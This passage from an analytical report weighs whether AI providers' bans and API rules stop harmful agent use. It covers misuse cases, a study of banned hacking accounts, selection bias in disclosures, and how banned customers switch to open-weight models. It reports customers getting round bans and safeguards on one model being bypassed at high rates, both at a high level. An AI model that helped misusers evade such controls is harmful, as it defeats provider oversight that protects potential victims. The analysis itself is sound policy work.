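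OpenAI's tip to Anthropic also concerned someone who had returned after a ban. It led Anthropic to a person in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of 50 and passing them off as the views of ordinary citizens. The posts had not spread beyond a group of fake accounts and local influencers, so in this case the two companies probably acted before much harm was done.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

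Individual cases can't show whether misuse is getting worse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The sample includes only those with enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, so the total number of bans is higher.

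About 80% of these customers had misused Claude Code, so most of the sample used agent software made by Anthropic, although some of the most dangerous customers built their own systems around it. Customers who used Claude Code were no more or less risky on average than those who used the API or the chat service.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the kind of attacker, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This means the accounts had become more worrying, but not necessarily that they had done more damage, because an account could reach medium risk without any known victim.

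Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk attackers, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, though Anthropic did add detectors for serious attacks during the year.

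The way the researchers chose accounts could also have raised the share. If Anthropic bans someone after a single request for a virus, the account probably has too little activity to classify. As the company gets faster at stopping unskilled attackers, fewer of them will qualify for the sample, which will then look more dangerous overall.

The study offers some indirect evidence about when bans happen. Anthropic's summary of the research, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, while 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Anthropic presumably banned the accounts that moved through networks after the break-in. It may have banned those that wrote malicious software before anyone used it, but the attackers still had copies.

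### Whether bans end operations or follow the damage

On the more favourable reading of this record, bans end operations that would otherwise have continued, and each ban helps the provider catch the next attacker sooner. Anthropic built new detectors after the extortion and espionage cases and shared what it learned with other companies and governments. It has also added safeguards that block some hacking requests to its most capable models in real time. By September 2026 it had found no malicious hacking on either the public Fable models or Mythos. Fable had only been out since June, but this is what one would expect if the blocking worked.

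Critics can reply that bans mostly come after the damage. VentureBeat made this argument about Mexico, writing that Anthropic's improvements came too late for 195 million taxpayers. That figure is larger than the country's population, so it must refer to records, not people. The point about timing still holds, because better detection doesn't help organisations that have already lost their data.

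Both readings are partly right, and which one fits better depends on how quickly the harm happens. A provider that needs several days to investigate can interrupt a propaganda campaign or the building of a surveillance system, but it can prevent a three-hour break-in only by blocking the request itself. Even so, a ban can protect the attacker's later targets. The French-speaking activist had broken into 14 of 42 targets, and some of the other 28 may have escaped because Anthropic intervened.

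Bans also work much better on agents than on the things agents make, which may not need the provider's model. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local computers with a local model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the platform.

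A provider can also act in time and still fail to keep a banned operator out. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for risky research on a virus. The requests came through a platform that served scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

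### The cases that nobody publishes

All these judgements rest on cases that someone, usually the provider, discovered and chose to publish. Anthropic says that it picked the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical.

The published cases are compatible with both very good and very bad enforcement. Suppose 100 criminals try to build harmful agents in a year. A good provider might block 85 of them at the first request, catch 10 after they have harmed someone, and miss 5. A bad one might block 5, catch 10 late, and miss 85. Both would publish only the 10 they caught late, since attempts that fail immediately are too dull to write up and the provider doesn't know about the ones it missed.

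Outside researchers see a different set of cases. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. The digest would therefore leave out careful attackers who escaped the provider's notice. Provider reports and outside research also don't always cover the same cases. Anthropic's September report, for example, covers the months of the Mexican breach but does not include it among its hacking case studies.

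Providers also have mixed motives when they report misuse. A dramatic case makes a company look vigilant and its model powerful, while a long delay before a ban makes the company look careless. Outsiders often can't check the details. Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign because it included no technical traces, such as network addresses, that they could search for independently. The September 2026 report improves on this by including many such traces.

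Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that researchers discovered attacks OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. There is no obvious reason to expect providers to disclose more about their customers' agents than about their own.

Even a completely open provider would see only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders rarely use only one platform and may use different models for different stages. The Mexican attacker used two companies' models, and the dating studio used at least three. Each provider might reasonably judge that the part it saw looked harmless.

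### Starting from the victims

The best way to avoid the selection problem would be to start with victims, whom investigators can find whether or not a provider noticed anything. Insurers, police forces and firms that investigate breaches could give an independent body a random sample of recent cases. The body would send technical traces from each case to the main providers, which would search their logs for matching activity. For every match, the provider would disclose the dates of the first harmful request, the first internal alert and the ban. The body could then compare these with the date the victim lost its data.

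With 300 matched cases, the body could estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often a ban came too late. But a sample of victims leaves out every attack that a provider prevented. To count prevented attacks, an auditor would need a second random sample drawn from all of the provider's bans and blocked requests, including accounts closed after one message. If *B* is the number of operations stopped before they harmed anyone and *H* is the number that caused harm, the share stopped in time is *B*/(*B* + *H*).

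The auditor would have to count operations rather than accounts. Otherwise, a criminal who lost nine accounts and robbed a company with the tenth would count as nine successes and one failure. The auditor would also have to judge which blocked attempts could have worked, because blocking an attempt that had no chance of working prevents very little harm.

The largest practical problem is that the provider may have already deleted the logs. Researchers exposed Bissa Scanner about seven months after it started. By then, a provider that deletes ordinary logs after 30 days would have lost most of the record unless it had flagged the account earlier. Flagged cases would therefore be the easiest to match, which would bring back some of the bias the sample was meant to remove. Stolen API keys are another problem because a match would lead first to the customer whose key was stolen.

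## What a customer who is cut off can use instead

A ban cuts the customer off from one company's models. The scaffold, the tools and the record of past work stay on the customer's machines, and the customer can connect them to another model. The customer therefore loses only whatever advantage the old model had over the best one it can still get.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, applied an early version of this argument to propaganda. A propagandist needs a model that writes convincingly, reliable access to it, a way to spread the text, and an audience that will believe it. Usage restrictions make access less reliable, which hinders the propagandist as long as the best model sold only through an API is much better than the best one that anyone can download. Goldstein and colleagues also noted that a propagandist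 might fine-tune a smaller, less capable model for the purpose.

Suppose that, after running costs, an agent is worth *V* dollars a month to its owner on the closed model and *S* dollars a month on the best substitute, and that switching costs *K* dollars once. Losing the closed model costs the owner *V* − *S* a month, plus *K*, but the owner will give up the agent only if *S* is too small to repay *K*. A ban can therefore cost a customer a lot without stopping the agent.

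### The gap in December 2026

Most of the leading open-weight models were two to six months behind closed models at release, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights came out. The scores come from the Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time.

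On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the best closed models. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

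The size of the gap depends heavily on the date. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that Kimi had scored 55 on another scale, the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin's *Prediction* had forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December, the day Raschka found Kimi three months behind.

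Other measurements give longer lags. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the early part of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Distillation may be one reason the gap is not wider.

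A lag in months implies a difference in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, a model *L* months behind can handle tasks 1/2^(*L*/*D*) as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates *L* at 4.4 months and *D* at 5.5, using METR's data. On these estimates, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as those a model 4.4 months behind can handle. If *D* fell to three months, the ratio would rise to 2.8, so the disadvantage can grow even if the lag stays the same.

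### Scores on agents' tasks

General indexes include a lot of question-answering, which matters less to someone who runs agents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), by the company that compiles both indexes, covers a test of office work in which agents produce spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes results for sudo L7, a set of 60 programming tasks that demand a senior engineer's judgement, such as choosing a design or spotting a hidden risk. The table combines these with other results from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Mozilla:

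| Test | Work | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine tasks in business software | Kimi K3, 53% | All scored lower |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a command line | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work with many files | Kimi K3, 1543 | Claude Fable 5, 1574 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work | Kimi K3, 1668 | Claude Fable 5, 1760 |
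| FrontierSWE | Real software problems | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 |
| sudo L7 | Senior engineering | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% |

The four-digit scores are Elo ratings. Under the usual formula, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, and a 92-point lead about 63%. Kimi K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase. All but the last of these results are from the summer, and many of the results in Mozilla's report come from developers testing their own models.

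The gap is close to zero for routine automation and very large for work that depends on judgement. But closed models also differ from each other on sudo L7. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 33.9%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below Kimi. A customer who lost Claude and switched to Gemini 4 Argon would have done no better on this test than one who switched to Kimi, an open-weight model.

### How many agents depend on closed models

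*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The only developers that ran their own models were the makers of those three families and Chinese developers.

This shows heavy dependence, but ten of the 30 agents are made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are unlikely to cut off their own products. The index also leaves out agents that take software engineering to set up, which excludes most of the agents that API customers build for themselves. Its cut-off date is also more than six months before Kimi K3 came out.

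Figures from 2026 suggest that many developers already have an alternative to closed models. In a survey reported by Mozilla, half of the developers used both open and closed models, and only 21% used closed models alone. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights or appeared to. OpenRouter's users presumably care more than most about being able to switch models, so its ranking overstates the popularity of open models in the market as a whole.

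The same survey found that the share of projects reaching production was 12 percentage points lower with open models. Developers complained most about the cost of computing (27%) and about security, privacy or compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Many firms may therefore use closed models because those models are less trouble to run.

### Moving the scaffold

Many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so software written for one model can often call another. Willison tried Kimi on the day it appeared, using an existing command that works with any such service when given a web address, a key and the model's name. Nine of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let users choose between models from different providers.

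Getting good results may take longer. Liu and Han's results suggest that a scaffold can lower a model's score by several points if it handles the model's replies badly. A customer would want to find such a fault before trusting the agent with anything important. This work might take an afternoon for the training-script agent and several weeks for a bank.

### Losing one provider or losing them all

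A customer banned by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google. If every maker of closed models turns it away, it can still rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts one. The customer then needs no hardware of its own, but the host can still close its account. Chocron and colleagues count these hosts among the vendors that could trace a harmful agent.

A ban by one of these hosts has much less effect than a ban by Anthropic. Any company with enough chips can offer Kimi, so a customer who loses one host can get the same model from another. Other companies can supply Claude only with Anthropic's consent.

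A customer has to run a model on its own hardware only if it has lost every host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single graphics chip holds. Smaller models need less, but Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Losing all hosted models is therefore a serious setback for an individual, but mostly an expense for a large firm.

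If the customer switches to a model that runs on their own machines, no provider can monitor, trace or shut it down either. A provider that bans a suspicious customer may therefore lose its only chance to learn what the customer does next. That is a reason to warn the likely victims as well as close the account.

### A customer who automates routine work

A firm whose agent files travel receipts could switch to an open-weight model if its provider banned it. The work consists of short, similar tasks, and an open-weight model ranked first on a test of such work in July. To switch, the firm would have to change some settings, rerun its tests and probably rewrite some prompts.

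It might then pay less. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Fable 5.2's. Cached text is discounted by 90% to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as on Fable, so only new text and output are cheaper. The busy agent that costs about $600 a day on Fable with caching would cost about $200 on Kimi. Kimi tends to write a lot, but even if it produced twice as many tokens, the bill would be about $290.

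Small differences in reliability could cancel much of the saving. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 receipts a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Staff would have to correct 40 receipts a day instead of 20. At $10 each, the extra corrections would cost $200 a day, about half of what the firm saved on tokens. A firm whose clients forbid Chinese models would also have to use something like Amazon Ergo, which is further behind, but it would still have a working agent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, and a ban would only make such a firm switch sooner.

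### A customer who uses agents for AI research

An AI laboratory has more to lose, because it needs agents for long and unfamiliar tasks. How much it loses depends on whether software can score the work. In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the scaffold measures each change and discards the failures, so a weaker model can make up for bad ideas with more attempts. The agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or one in 35, which takes about 58 hours at 12 experiments an hour. If a substitute found only one improvement in 50 experiments, it would need 1,000 experiments and about 83 hours to find as many, so the laboratory would lose about a day and pay for the extra chip time.

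Extra attempts help much less when nobody can score the result quickly, such as when an agent chooses a line of research or designs a month-long experiment. The results on sudo L7 suggest that closed models have their largest lead in this kind of work.

A laboratory cut off for good would always work with older agents. If the lag stayed at three months, the laboratory might reach each result about three months after a rival with full access. If better agents also speed up research on the next agents, the rival's lead could grow. A three-month delay matters little to the firm with the receipts, but it could decide which laboratory first builds a much stronger system.

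The behaviour of barred companies suggests that the gap matters to them. Alibaba has its own capable models, yet according to Anthropic it used thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, partly for help with research on model design. Much of that traffic was for distillation, so it doesn't show how much better Claude was as a research agent. But Alibaba probably wouldn't have done this if its own models had worked as well.

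### What a delay would have to buy

Supporters of API controls can reply that even a few months' delay is valuable, and their best example comes from hacking. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The report, published five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had similarly strong abilities. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the five-month gap roughly matches Barry's estimate.

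A five-month delay avoids five months of attacks, but it doesn't reduce later attacks unless defenders use the time. If they fix weaknesses during the delay, and the fixes prevent a fifth of later attacks, they avoid almost another five months' worth of harm over the next two years. Finding 10,000 weaknesses has this effect only if someone fixes them before attackers find them.

Anthropic gained this head start by withholding the model from the public. A usage policy for a public model would probably give defenders less time, because attackers could use the model until the provider caught them. It is also harder to say what a delay would achieve in AI research. Defenders could start work on known software at once, but people worried about self-improving AI have no comparable list of repairs. Within a few months, governments would need to pass a law or researchers would need to finish a method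 of controlling stronger systems, and that law or method would have to remain useful after open-weight models caught up.

### The gap that would make API rules decisive or pointless

API rules would determine whether third parties could build a kind of agent if closed models could run it, open-weight models could not, and every provider of a good enough closed model enforced the same rules. A wider gap between open and closed models makes it more likely that only closed models could run the agent. At Mozilla's rate of progress, a lag of a year would mean that closed models could handle tasks 4.5 times as long. A laboratory could not easily make up that difference by running more experiments or dividing the work into smaller pieces. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every three months, the ratio would be 16. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making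 more valuable tasks possible, and open models are always catching up. There may therefore always be some agents that only closed models can run.

API rules would be almost pointless if open-weight models lagged closed ones by only a few weeks, since a customer might need that long to move its scaffold anyway. They are already pointless for any agent that an open-weight model runs well enough, and would remain so even if the lag grew, because people who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it. The rules already can't stop people from building agents that file receipts or improve a short training script, and the same may be true for much of hacking.
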